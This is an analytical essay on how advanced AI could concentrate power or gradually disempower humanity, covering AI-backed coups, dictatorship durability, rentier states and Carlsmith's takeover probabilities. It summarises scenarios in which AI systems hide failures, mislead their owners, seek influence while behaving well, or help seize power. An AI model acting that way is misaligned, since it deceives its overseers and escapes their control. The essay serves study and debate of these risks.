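In an imaginary democracy, the president has two years left in a final term. The ministries stop replacing officials who retire and give more and more routine decisions to AI agents, which are cheaper. The army automates its drones, supplies and guard duties because a hostile neighbour is doing the same. Both sets of systems take instructions from the president's office, and nothing requires them to obey a court. The president then declares an emergency and cancels the election. The courts rule against this, crowds protest, and several generals resign. But the agents keep collecting taxes and paying salaries, the machines keep guarding the ministries, and nobody else has enough force to remove the president.

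The early steps don't require a plot, because ministries and armies have ordinary reasons to automate, and people could lose influence this way without anyone exploiting it. Presidents have also tried the later step of seizing power. Alberto Fujimori closed Peru's congress in 1992 and succeeded because the army backed him, whereas Yoon's soldiers hesitated. The president in the imaginary country doesn't need soldiers' support.

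The country's parliament could most easily prevent a takeover by making sure the AI systems don't take orders only from the president. It could require them to obey court rulings, or divide control of them among several offices, years before anyone thought of cancelling an election. The most demanding step in a takeover comes later, when the generals and the crowds fail to stop it. For them to fail, nearly all the work that keeps the state going must be automated, because a few hundred technicians who could shut down the machines would have as much influence as Berlin's power workers had in 1920.

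Steckler (2026) argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that seizing military power is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. He is writing about rogue AI systems that overthrow governments by force. His doubts apply less well to a president, who already lawfully commands the army, than to the head of an AI company, who starts with no army and has a government watching. That government can act quickly, as the United States did when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models.

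In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous nonplus (2026) ranks the candidates similarly. Assuming superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend, nonplus puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. More than half of that probability comes from routes involving a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and an elected leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that depend on a company's leader alone add up to about 8%. The estimates combine gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings, so the ranking is more useful than the percentages.

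### What governments and companies have done so far

Some governments are openly planning to replace officials with AI. According to Gunitsky, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of the federal government's operations within two years. A year earlier, Russia's digital development minister had said that AI could replace half of that country's officials. Democracies are experimenting too. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister gave a program called Diella the title of minister for public procurement. These announcements are good evidence that leaders want to automate administration, but they don't show that AI agents can do the work.

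Armies have done more to replace soldiers at the front than to replace human judgement. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade reported that it had captured a Russian position, and the men in it, using only drones and ground robots. People steered the machines from a distance, so the brigade still depended on operators who could refuse. Their ability to refuse would stop being a check only if one person could direct a great many machines, or if the machines chose their own actions under general orders. That summer the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Davidson and colleagues recommend using several suppliers, though this helps only if the department doesn't later put one company's model in charge of everything.

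AI companies regularly use models that the public cannot, including the one that broke into Hugging Face. American and British government institutes have tested several models before release since 2024, but a few weeks of testing gives them much less freedom to use a model than its developer has. No company is known to have had a lead so large that its rivals and its government could not respond, which is the situation Davidson and colleagues fear.

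AI companies have begun to publish rules that bear on this risk. In January 2026 Anthropic released a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to behave. In it, the company asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic makes the request. OpenAI pledged in 2025 not to let anyone use its models to erode participation in civic life.

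A model can follow such a rule only if it recognises what it is taking part in. Many orders in a coup, such as sending fuel to a barracks or changing the guards at a television station, would look harmless to the agent that received them. Anthropic also notes that its constitution does not fully cover some models it trains for specialised uses, and a government that wanted an obedient model could ask for a specialised one. The rules are still worth having because they give staff and outsiders a written standard to hold the company to.

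### Are the controllers the greater danger?

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied to the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction the day it was published. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, they argued that the signatories had the wrong danger in mind, because a "rogue human" with AI's help could do whatever harm a rogue AI might do, much earlier, and was far more likely to do it. In their view, the history of technology suggests that the greatest risks come from people who use it to gather power and wealth. They argued that the industry leaders who had signed were best placed to do this, and that the rules those leaders proposed against rogue AI would entrench them further.

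The point about timing is strong, because people can misuse AI systems before those systems are able to act alone. The appeal to history is weaker, because earlier technologies could not make plans, so people had no reason to ask whether the technology or its owner was more dangerous. If AI systems do become able to act alone, people will face danger from both the systems and their owners.

Lazar and colleagues wanted to lower the priority of extinction, but their argument doesn't lower the priority of existential risk as a whole if the people who control AI could make their control permanent. They also wrote that signatories who thought extinction was near should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to national governments. This was more a challenge than a proposal. By nonplus's ranking, it would give the technology to the people most likely to misuse it. In a later essay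 for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Lazar and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar warn that AI agents could give a handful of firms unprecedented leverage over the state, and give would-be autocrats more precise surveillance.

Marcus argues that a decade of "Doomer" talk has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because venture capitalists "toss in billions more" each time someone warns that AI will kill us all. He thinks the people who gave these warnings have "aided and abetted a concentration of power" that is itself dangerous, and that none of the safety work they paid for has solved the core problem.

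Some history supports this charge. OpenAI's founders started the company in 2015 partly because they feared what others might do with advanced AI, and several of them talked about extinction while raising money. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in part over safety, then built one of its main rivals. But ChatGPT's growth to a hundred million users in about two months gave investors a simpler reason to invest in AI after 2022, and Marcus offers no evidence about what moved them. Even if he is right about the investors, the warnings could still be true, and the concentration of power would be a more urgent problem.

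### How dictatorships end

A coup is an existential catastrophe only if its results are permanent and affect everyone, and no dictatorship has been permanent or worldwide. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008.

| How the leader fell | Number of leaders | What AI would have to do to prevent it |
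|---|---|---|
| A coup by insiders | 205 | Replace the officers and officials who might plot |
| A popular uprising | 32 | Keep people from organising, or defeat them without human troops |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | Make the ruler able to ignore strikes and lost taxes |
| Assassination | 20 | Guard the ruler without armed people nearby |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | Deter or defeat other states |

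About two thirds of these leaders fell to people on their own side, and those are the people AI could replace. But Gunitsky argues that a dictator who got rid of disloyal officials would come to depend on a much smaller group, the engineers who maintain the AI. He and Schneier call them digital praetorians, after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes sold the throne. An engineer who sided with a challenger could delay a warning by a few hours, and nobody around the dictator would understand the system well enough to notice. Russia's government already makes concessions to keep such people. When IT specialists began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it offered them subsidised mortgages and deferments from conscription.

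Most autocracies would also have to rent their AI from abroad. The American companies OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the Emirates' main AI project, a giant data centre, so the US government could interfere with it. Rulers have often chosen foreign guards because foreigners have few local allies to plot with, but a foreign supplier that can cut off the service has power over the ruler that a hired guard lacks.

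These objections hold only if AI systems continue to need human engineers. Gunitsky expects that they will for the foreseeable future, though he spoke to one prominent AI researcher who was convinced they soon would not. If the researcher is right, AI will replace the praetorians too. The ruler would then depend entirely on machines that no one around him could check, and misalignment would threaten him as well. Gunitsky's essay opens with a Stanisław Lem fable in which a suspicious king has himself extended through his whole capital so that nobody is left to betray him, but when he falls asleep, his dreams start to conspire.

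AI has already made revolt harder. Software can watch far more people than informants can, at much lower cost, and CNAS (2020), a Washington think tank, noted that people who assume they are being watched change their behaviour without anyone having to use force. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), finds that dissidents now find it much harder to organise anonymously, most of all in Xinjiang, where China combines biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to monitor the Uyghurs.

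But knowing who the dissidents are doesn't stop them. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) points out that regimes still rely on henchmen who can shirk, defect or disobey. A government also has to decide how suspicious someone must look before it acts. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* explains that a low threshold punishes harmless people and creates new enemies, while a high one misses real threats, and that China has swung between the two. Better AI would reduce these errors, but people who know what the system looks for can hide it. Lian's objection is the more important one, though it would mostly stop applying if machines could make the arrests.

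An economic collapse usually brings down a ruler through people, such as unpaid soldiers or striking workers. A ruler whose machines produced most of the country's wealth would be less vulnerable to this, much as oil income lets some monarchies keep taxes low and pay their security forces well. But the machines would still need new chips, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the equipment that prints the most advanced ones.

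Even a dictator who avoids all of this will die, but the regime usually survives. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found that it did in 92% of the 79 cases between 1946 and 2014 in which a dictator died in office. A successor may have different goals, though. Mao Zedong's party kept power after his death in 1976, but within a few years it allowed private business.

AI might prevent even this kind of change. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that a regime could record its aims in AI systems, store many copies, and have them correct any copy whose aims changed. They concluded that institutions run by such systems could pursue the same aims for millions of years if no outside force intervened. Computers already preserve files by comparing copies, whereas a human institution has to persuade each new generation to keep its aims. The argument requires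 developers to give AI systems precise aims that stay fixed, which nobody can do yet.

The condition about outside forces is hard to meet. Foreign armies ended the rule of the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, and a modern dictator's rivals would have AI too. Humanity would lose its say only if one group dominated the whole world, or if small groups took over every powerful state and none of those states later freed the others. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not conquer its rivals before losing that lead. A lead in AI might instead grow, if the leader's systems sped up its own research, but a rival that saw this coming would have a strong reason to act early.

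A dictatorship that AI made more stable would still almost certainly end eventually if it kept even a small chance of falling each year. A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year has about a 13% chance of lasting a century (0.98¹⁰⁰). If AI cut that yearly risk to 0.5%, the chance would rise to 61%, but the regime would still have less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years (0.995¹⁰⁰⁰).

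But the regime's yearly chance of falling might keep shrinking. If it started at 2% and fell by a twentieth every year, as the machines improved and the opposition lost heart, the regime would have about a two-in-three chance of never falling. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* gives a reason to take this seriously. Very rapid AI progress could bring many new ways of making power last in quick succession, and the paper puts the chance that such progress starts within ten years at more than one in three. In the shrinking case, half of all the danger to the regime comes in its first 14 years, when it is most likely to need people who can still refuse to cooperate.

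## Could humanity lose its influence without any attack?

A state that no longer needed its people might stop serving them, even if nobody had seized power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could permanently lose control over its future in this way, as AI takes over human work in the economy, culture and government. They argue that this could happen without a sudden breakthrough, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. The idea reached a wide public in October 2026 through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, in which one researcher called it "a civilization-scale problem".

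### Why institutions serve people

People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott. They also influence institutions without trying, because a company or government that depends on people has to keep them alive, able to work and reasonably willing. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more, and that we overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

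A café sells coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because someone pays them to work. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. If AI did most work better and more cheaply, wages would shrink, and ordinary customers would have less effect on what companies make. A company that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to faster rivals. Even the expectation of automation could speed up this shift. A student who expects AI to do accounting soon has little reason to train as an accountant, and a shortage of accountants gives companies more reason to use AI.

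Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that this need helps explain why states came to educate their people and give them political rights. Britain, for instance, gave the vote to nearly all men in 1918, after conscripting more than two million of them.

Culture depends on people too, since ideas have so far survived only when people held them and passed them on. The Shakers, a Christian sect whose members give up sex, had several thousand members in the 1840s and have two or three today. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep an idea spreading regardless of its effect on the people who believed it. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes turned into an erratic character called Sydney. People wrote about Sydney online, their writing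 became training data, and a few lines of prompting can now make other companies' models imitate Sydney.

States regulate companies and public opinion restrains states, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections between institutions can also spread harm, as when tobacco companies spent their profits on lobbying and advertising. Companies that profited from replacing workers could likewise pay to influence politicians and public opinion, and the looser rules that followed would increase their profits. Fixing one institution can also put more strain on another. If the state replaces lost wages with payments, people recover their income but come to depend on the state just as it depends less on them.

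### A state with different taxpayers

Imagine a democracy of 10 million people that manages to tax its AI companies. Its yearly revenue, in billions of crowns after inflation, might change like this:

| Source of revenue | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | 120 | 30 |
| Taxes on household spending | 50 | 60 |
| Taxes on AI companies | 4 | 480 |
| Everything else | 26 | 30 |
| Total | 200 | 600 |

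In 2050 the government has three times as much money, and it spends half of it on paying every citizen 30,000 crowns a year. Most people live better than they did in 2030, but the government has less reason to care how they are doing.

In 2030, a training scheme that cost 5 billion crowns and raised wages by 10% would bring in an extra 12 billion in wage taxes. In 2050, the same scheme would bring in 3 billion, less than it cost. A new power line that raised the AI companies' tax payments by 10% would bring in 0.4 billion in 2030 and 48 billion in 2050, so a finance minister in 2050 would build the power line.

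People would also have less to bargain with. If half of all workers went on strike for a month in 2030, the state would lose 5 billion crowns in wage taxes, or 2.5% of its revenue. The same strike in 2050 would lose it 1.25 billion, or 0.2%. But an AI company that paid a quarter of the AI taxes would put 20% of the state's revenue at risk if it threatened to move abroad. Even the 60 billion the state collects from household spending would largely be its own money coming back, because people would be spending the payments it gave them.

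These figures don't prove that a government would cut the payment, since voters could still remove a government that tried. But people would have little besides their votes to protect them, whereas wages, taxes and the threat of a strike had once helped too.

The example assumes the state can collect the money. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) favours taxing AI companies' revenue over taxing each token, a small unit of text that a model produces. It also discusses the objection that a domestic tax would send customers to untaxed models abroad. A state that lost its revenue from wage taxes and failed to tax AI could not replace people's wages even if it wanted to.

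### Two earlier versions

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had already described a slow loss of control, which he called "going out with a whimper", in *What failure looks like* (2019). He started from the fact that trial and error works best on goals people can measure. Reported crimes are easier to measure than safety, so an AI system running a police force might learn to discourage complaints and hide its failures. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable companies, but when they tried to use the profits to change something, their advisers would mislead them into thinking they had succeeded. People would correct such problems for a while, until the whole system became too complicated for them to understand.

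In Christiano's second story, which ends with a "bang", training might also produce systems that seek influence and behave well only while that gains them more of it. During a war or a natural disaster, many of these systems could fail or turn on people at once, and people would depend on them too much to recover. Both of Christiano's stories assume that developers have failed to make AI systems do what their users intend. Kulveit and colleagues make the bolder claim that solving this problem would not be enough to preserve human influence.

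In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts decisive risk, in which a superintelligence causes one sudden catastrophe, with what she calls accumulative risk, in which smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Her scenario, set in 2035, is a "perfect storm" called MISTER, after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and infringement of rights. Years of fake videos and mass surveillance have left people unwilling to believe their governments, and trading algorithms have made markets fragile. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments cannot cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

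This scenario does contain an attack, but Kasirzadeh argues that a healthier society would have survived it. She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and answers that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed. Those connections could help a collapse spread, but that doesn't explain why the survivors could never rebuild. Connections also help people recover. After Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, companies on other continents had vaccines in use by the end of the year. Kasirzadeh's account is therefore more convincing about how the world could become fragile than about why a collapse would be permanent.

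Gradual disempowerment need not involve a collapse. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure basic needs. They compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now have better tools and a wider audience than ever, but who live in states that others run. Absolute disempowerment could follow if AI companies outbid people for land and energy and made food unaffordable.

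### People would still have votes and property

Pensioners are a good reason to doubt that people need to be useful to have influence. They pay little tax on wages and don't serve in the army, yet elected governments are usually afraid to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote. Voting might protect everyone in the imaginary country of 2050 in the same way.

But pensioners live among workers who have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, and under governments run by people. Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant. Voters could then replace the politicians without changing much. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) is more pessimistic and calls it "simply delusional" to expect today's democratic institutions to restrain the big technology companies and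 their AI. That is too strong, since the United States broke up Standard Oil in 1911 and AT&T in the 1980s, although neither company paid most of the government's taxes.

People would also still own things, including shares in AI companies. Shareholders could live on the profits and, in principle, tell the companies what to do. Kulveit and colleagues counter with Beren Millidge's point that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting from a very strong position. But the aristocrats lost it to other people, and many stayed rich. Their decline is evidence that owners can lose relative power when a new source of wealth grows quickly, but it isn't evidence that humans as a whole can lose power.

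If people control half of an economy's wealth, and their wealth grows by 5% a year while total wealth grows by 15%, after 20 years they will control only about 8% (0.5 × (1.05/1.15)²⁰), even though they will be more than two and a half times as rich. This can happen only if something other than people controls the rest. AI-run companies would have to reinvest their profits for decades without their legal owners being able to stop them.

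A reader of one of Kulveit's later posts asked why companies would end up doing things catastrophic for their own shareholders. One answer is that investors are misled, as Christiano describes, but this happens because their AI advisers don't serve them. People whose advisers did serve them would be much harder to dispossess.

### Would loyal advisers be enough?

An AI adviser that really worked for its user could warn a shareholder that a new company structure would leave shareholders powerless, or warn a voter about a law. People would not need to be noble or well organised to act on these warnings, because most people with power want to keep it. Ryan Greenblatt, who estimated deaths after an AI takeover, has recommended AI representatives for individuals as one of the best defences.

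Kulveit agrees that individual AI representatives would help, and the 2025 paper recommends them. But in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* he objects that companies and states would have AI representatives too, and could pay for better ones. Someone who sues a large company today has a worse legal team, but the lawyers on both sides are human, and the weaker side sometimes outsmarts the stronger. A citizen's cheap model would have less chance against a company's best model running on far more computing power. The company's AI systems could also work to a single plan, while millions of personal advisers would pursue different aims.

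Kulveit concludes that people would need a state committed to keeping its citizens powerful. One reader suggested that the state could give everyone an equally capable representative and have the representatives debate in a giant parliament. This would remove the advantage of wealth, but people would have to trust the state, one of the institutions they were trying to control, to run the parliament fairly.

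The two sides also disagree about the effects of competition. Suppose one company tells its AI to gain as much market share as possible, and a rival does the same but requires people to approve every major decision. People who fear gradual disempowerment expect the first company to win. Their critics answer that both companies might survive, and that the first company's owners would still collect the profits, as a restaurant owner does after leaving the menu to the chef. The critics are right that delegating decisions is different from giving up ownership. How long that difference lasts depends on how much human approval slows a company down. A company could survive being 1% slower than its rivals, but probably not a hundred times slower.

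Advice can weaken people even when they keep their goals. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models this mathematically and measures the loss at time t as:

Dis(t) = V(alone) − E[V(t)]

V(alone) is how well the person could have done at the start with no adviser. E[V(t)] is how well they can expect to do from time t onwards, given how they now behave. Both are measured against the person's original aims. If someone could have achieved 70% of those aims alone, and after years of advice can expect to achieve 55%, the loss is 15 percentage points. If the adviser helps, the loss can be negative, meaning the person gains. In the model, as the adviser's influence grows, the person can achieve less by ignoring it. This result comes from the model's assumptions, not from measurements, so it is only a warning about what could happen.

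*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for early signs of the problem: cases in which the model might distort what users believed or valued, or lead them to act against their own values. Taking the model's advice did not count by itself. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but they were more common when people discussed matters such as their relationships. The more worrying finding is that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for harm, because a company that trains its models to please users could make such conversations more common.

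### What oil states can teach

Some governments already live on money their citizens do not earn, usually from oil. Political scientists call them rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues use them as evidence that a state can grow less responsive to its people when it doesn't need their taxes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) suggests that AI workers could make every industry resemble mining or drilling, because owners could produce wealth without human labour.

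Oil states differ widely, however. One man has ruled Equatorial Guinea since 1979, and most people there have gained little from the oil. Norway is one of the world's most democratic countries and saves its oil money in a public fund. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about the last two. Saudi citizens pay no income tax on their wages, and their government provides free health care. But they have little say in how they are governed, so they are a better example of comfort without influence than of poverty.

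Researchers disagree about whether oil causes dictatorship. The political scientist Michael Ross found that oil had made authoritarian governments more durable since about 1980. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found no such effect. Norway had a working democracy for decades before it found oil in 1969 and has kept it since, which suggests that institutions built beforehand can survive a change in where the government gets its money.

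This is the most hopeful evidence for today's democracies, but Norway's case tests only part of the argument. The oil fund pays for only about a fifth to a quarter of the government's budget, so the government still relies on taxes on people and ordinary businesses. Every oil state also needs human soldiers, clerks and engineers. No state has yet been able to do without its people's labour as well as their money.

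### Time to react

Slow change ought to be easier to correct than a sudden takeover. If human institutions set the pace, as Narayanan and Kapoor hold, people could have decades to respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group leave this response out. He says they count feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that slows or reverses the decline, so the societies they describe slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He points out that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Customers who think a bank will fail withdraw their money, and workers who expect AI to replace them could organise while their employers still need them.

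Jedlička doesn't find this entirely reassuring, because he thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause a major social conflict, which he calls a social singularity. But he is right that events could probably change course at more points on the way to disempowerment than the published scenarios allow. Factory workers in 19th-century Britain, for example, endured terrible conditions and then won shorter hours, legal unions and eventually the vote.

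Those workers could stop the factories by staying at home, but Kulveit and colleagues' best reply is that AI would weaken this kind of pressure over time. In the imaginary country, a protest movement in 2030 could threaten the state's revenue, while one in 2050 would have to rely on votes and persuasion. Slow change therefore leaves time to correct course, but correction would work best at the beginning, when the problem is hardest to see. Christiano expects that people would get richer for a while and that educated observers would honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong. He adds that a country that slowed down alone would fall behind economically and militarily.

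### What would make the loss permanent?

Losing influence is an existential catastrophe only if people can never get it back. That permanent loss is the last step in the chain that Sienicki and Sienicki describe. The imaginary country has not reached that point in 2050, because its parliament could still tax the AI companies more heavily, put people back in charge of ministries or buy shares for every citizen.

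People have reversed automation before. In 2008 the Netherlands went back to paper ballots after campaigners showed how easily someone could tamper with its voting machines. The switch was easy because plenty of people could still count ballots. Taking back a tax system that AI had run for 30 years would be much harder if no official remembered how it worked.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that this kind of forgetting can make the loss of human influence permanent. Institutions come to treat human judgement as slow and expensive, so they delegate more decisions to AI. People then lose the skills to judge those decisions, until nobody can challenge them. The last step is weaker than the others, because people can relearn lost skills. AI could even teach those skills, unless somebody with power over the AI prevented it.

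Force and competition are more plausible reasons why a loss of influence could be permanent. A government with automated police might be able to stop any movement to restore human control, even if it had acquired them only to fight crime. And if keeping people in charge made a country much weaker, its rivals could conquer or outgrow it. Kulveit and colleagues quote a warning from a study of competition between states: "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". On this view, the most powerful countries could be the ones whose people had the least influence.

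People could still regain their influence, because governments can agree to limit the competition between them. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to restrict missile defences that each would otherwise have felt obliged to build. The loss becomes permanent if no group of people can still make and enforce such an agreement across the most powerful states. That condition is hard to meet, and the case for gradual disempowerment as an existential risk is much weaker on why the loss would be permanent than on why it would happen.

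### Signs to look for

The first three rows below come from a list of things Kulveit and colleagues propose to measure. The last is a specific version of their suggestion to check whether democratic methods still affect what governments do.

| Measurement | Worrying trend | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of economic output | A long, steep fall | It can fall for reasons unrelated to AI |
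| Spending that AI systems decide on without human approval | A growing share of all spending | The owners may still be able to stop it |
| Widely read or watched material made mainly by AI | AI makes most of it | People may still choose what they want |
| How closely new laws follow voters' wishes | Voters' wishes matter less and less | AI-made material may have shaped those wishes |

Wages alone would be a poor warning sign, because in a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues they rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before AI can do every task. The last measurement comes closest to measuring influence itself, and political scientists have already tried it. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared Americans' preferences with what the government did on 1,779 policy questions between 1981 and 2002. After accounting for the influence of rich people and organised interests,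 they found that average citizens had little or no independent effect. Critics answered that average and rich Americans usually wanted the same thing, which makes their effects hard to separate. If researchers repeated the study every few years, they could at least see whether average citizens' effect was shrinking, though it may already be close to zero.

Nobody has yet shown that this process is under way. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports that an MIT study of more than 20 companies found employees moving into supervisory roles, but describes the broader loss of influence as a possible future, "not a measured outcome". Moving into these roles could increase or reduce employees' influence. A clerk who now supervises ten AI agents has more influence if she can reject their work, but less if she approves everything because she has no time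 to read it.

For military AI, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment and suggests studies following the same systems over many years might detect it early. Institutions could begin with a simpler test. Hospitals already practise working without their computers in case of a cyberattack, and a tax office could similarly spend one week a year making its decisions without AI and record how many of them its staff could still make.

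## How likely is a whole chain of events?

A causal route can be unlikely as a whole even when every step looks plausible. Estimating how likely an AI catastrophe is means combining the probabilities of the steps, and the choice of method can change the estimate a great deal.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* puts a number on every link of one route, in which misaligned AI systems take power from people by 2070. It multiplies six probabilities, each of which assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. For three steps the rule is:

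P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same six steps to superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on short-term questions. Carlsmith, whose employer paid for the exercise, reported their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
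|---|---|---|
| People can build, and afford, AI that meets Carlsmith's three conditions | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
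| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six steps, multiplied | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith puts the overall chance of a trillion dollars of damage at about 14% (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65). The 65% in the table is higher because it assumes that people can build such systems, want to, and find safe ones much harder to make. Those conditions make the damage more likely, so a high figure is reasonable.

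In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate steps. Companies now compete to sell AI agents, and AI has solved famous research problems. Someone who therefore treats the first two rows as certain and keeps his other figures gets a total of 9.9%. Carlsmith presents his figures as rough. When he tried low and high figures for each step, the total ran from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

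The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first half of the route. They gave the first three steps together a 42% chance, against his 21%. If those steps happen, they gave the rest a 0.5% chance, against his 25%. They expected people to build dangerous systems and then stop them. The forecasts differ most on whether a trillion dollars of damage would grow into the disempowerment of everyone. A trillion dollars is roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, and one estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States alone at $16 trillion, so the world can absorb damage on that scale. But an AI system, unlike a hurricane, could use the money or computers it had stolen to become more powerful.

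The probability of the bottom step depends partly on how "existential catastrophe" is defined. Carlsmith means a catastrophe for humanity's long-term potential, and some people think a future run by AI systems might turn out well. If permanent loss of human control counts as an existential catastrophe in itself, the bottom step is certain once the step above it has happened, and the product of the superforecasters' estimates rises from 0.2% to 0.5%.

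When Good Judgment asked the superforecasters for the probability of the whole route, they said 1%, five times the product of their median estimates for the separate steps. Each forecaster could still have been consistent, because a group's median for the whole route doesn't have to equal the product of its medians for the steps. But critics of this method predict that the product will be lower than the direct estimate, as it was here.

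### Two ways to get the sum wrong

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. When Trump had cleared four of them, betting markets gave him a 74% chance, while Silver's 50% for each of the remaining two implied 25%. Yudkowsky called Silver's method the "Multiple-Stage Fallacy" and blamed three habits. People imagine that the early steps have happened but don't revise the probabilities of the later ones enough. They treat steps as necessary when they can be bypassed. And they avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so adding steps pushes the total towards zero. A forecaster who never goes above 80% cannot give a ten-step event more than an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰), even if every step is nearly certain.

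Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that freezing the dead will ever let anyone revive them. Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities, and asked for more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. One reader quoted a participant in an earlier forecasting project who recalled that the best forecasters there routinely multiplied the probabilities of steps. Kaufman is right that the arithmetic is sound, but the result can still be wrong if people put bad estimates into it. Carlsmith tried to guard against this by redoing his argument with three steps instead of six. He got about 5% again, although knowing his first answer may have influenced the second.

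The opposite mistake is to conclude that a story is likely because every link in it is believable. Suppose a route has four links, each with a 50% chance given the earlier ones. The whole route then has a 6.25% chance (0.5⁴). If three such routes are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 17.6% (1 − 0.9375³).

Real routes have causes in common, which can move the total either way. All three might begin with the same two links, such as someone building very capable AI and companies giving it wide access. Blocking either link would then block every route, so the total is lower. Or everything might depend on how careful governments turn out to be. Say there is an even chance that they are careless, in which case every link has an 80% chance, or careful, in which case every link has a 20% chance. Each link still has a 50% chance on average, but the links now tend to hold or fail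 together:

| Assumption | One route | At least one of three |
|---|---|---|
| Every link is independent | 6.25% | 17.6% |
| The three routes share their first two links | 6.25% | 14.5% |
| Every link depends on how careful governments are | 20.6% | 39.9% |

A forecaster who correctly accounted for the possibility that governments are careless would give the first link 50% and the next three 68%, 76% and 79%, because each link that holds is evidence of carelessness. That puts the whole chain at about 20%. Many people would give every link 50% and get about 6%.

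The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how adding up routes can also mislead. If someone lists ten independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe and gives each a 5% chance, the chance of at least one happening is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the true figure for each is 1%, the total is under 10%. Few people notice the difference between 1% and 5% when judging one route at a time.

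### Four ways to survive

Three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity might come through. They name four ways:

- Technical plateau: the science is too hard, so AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful.
- Alignment: AI becomes that powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
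- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

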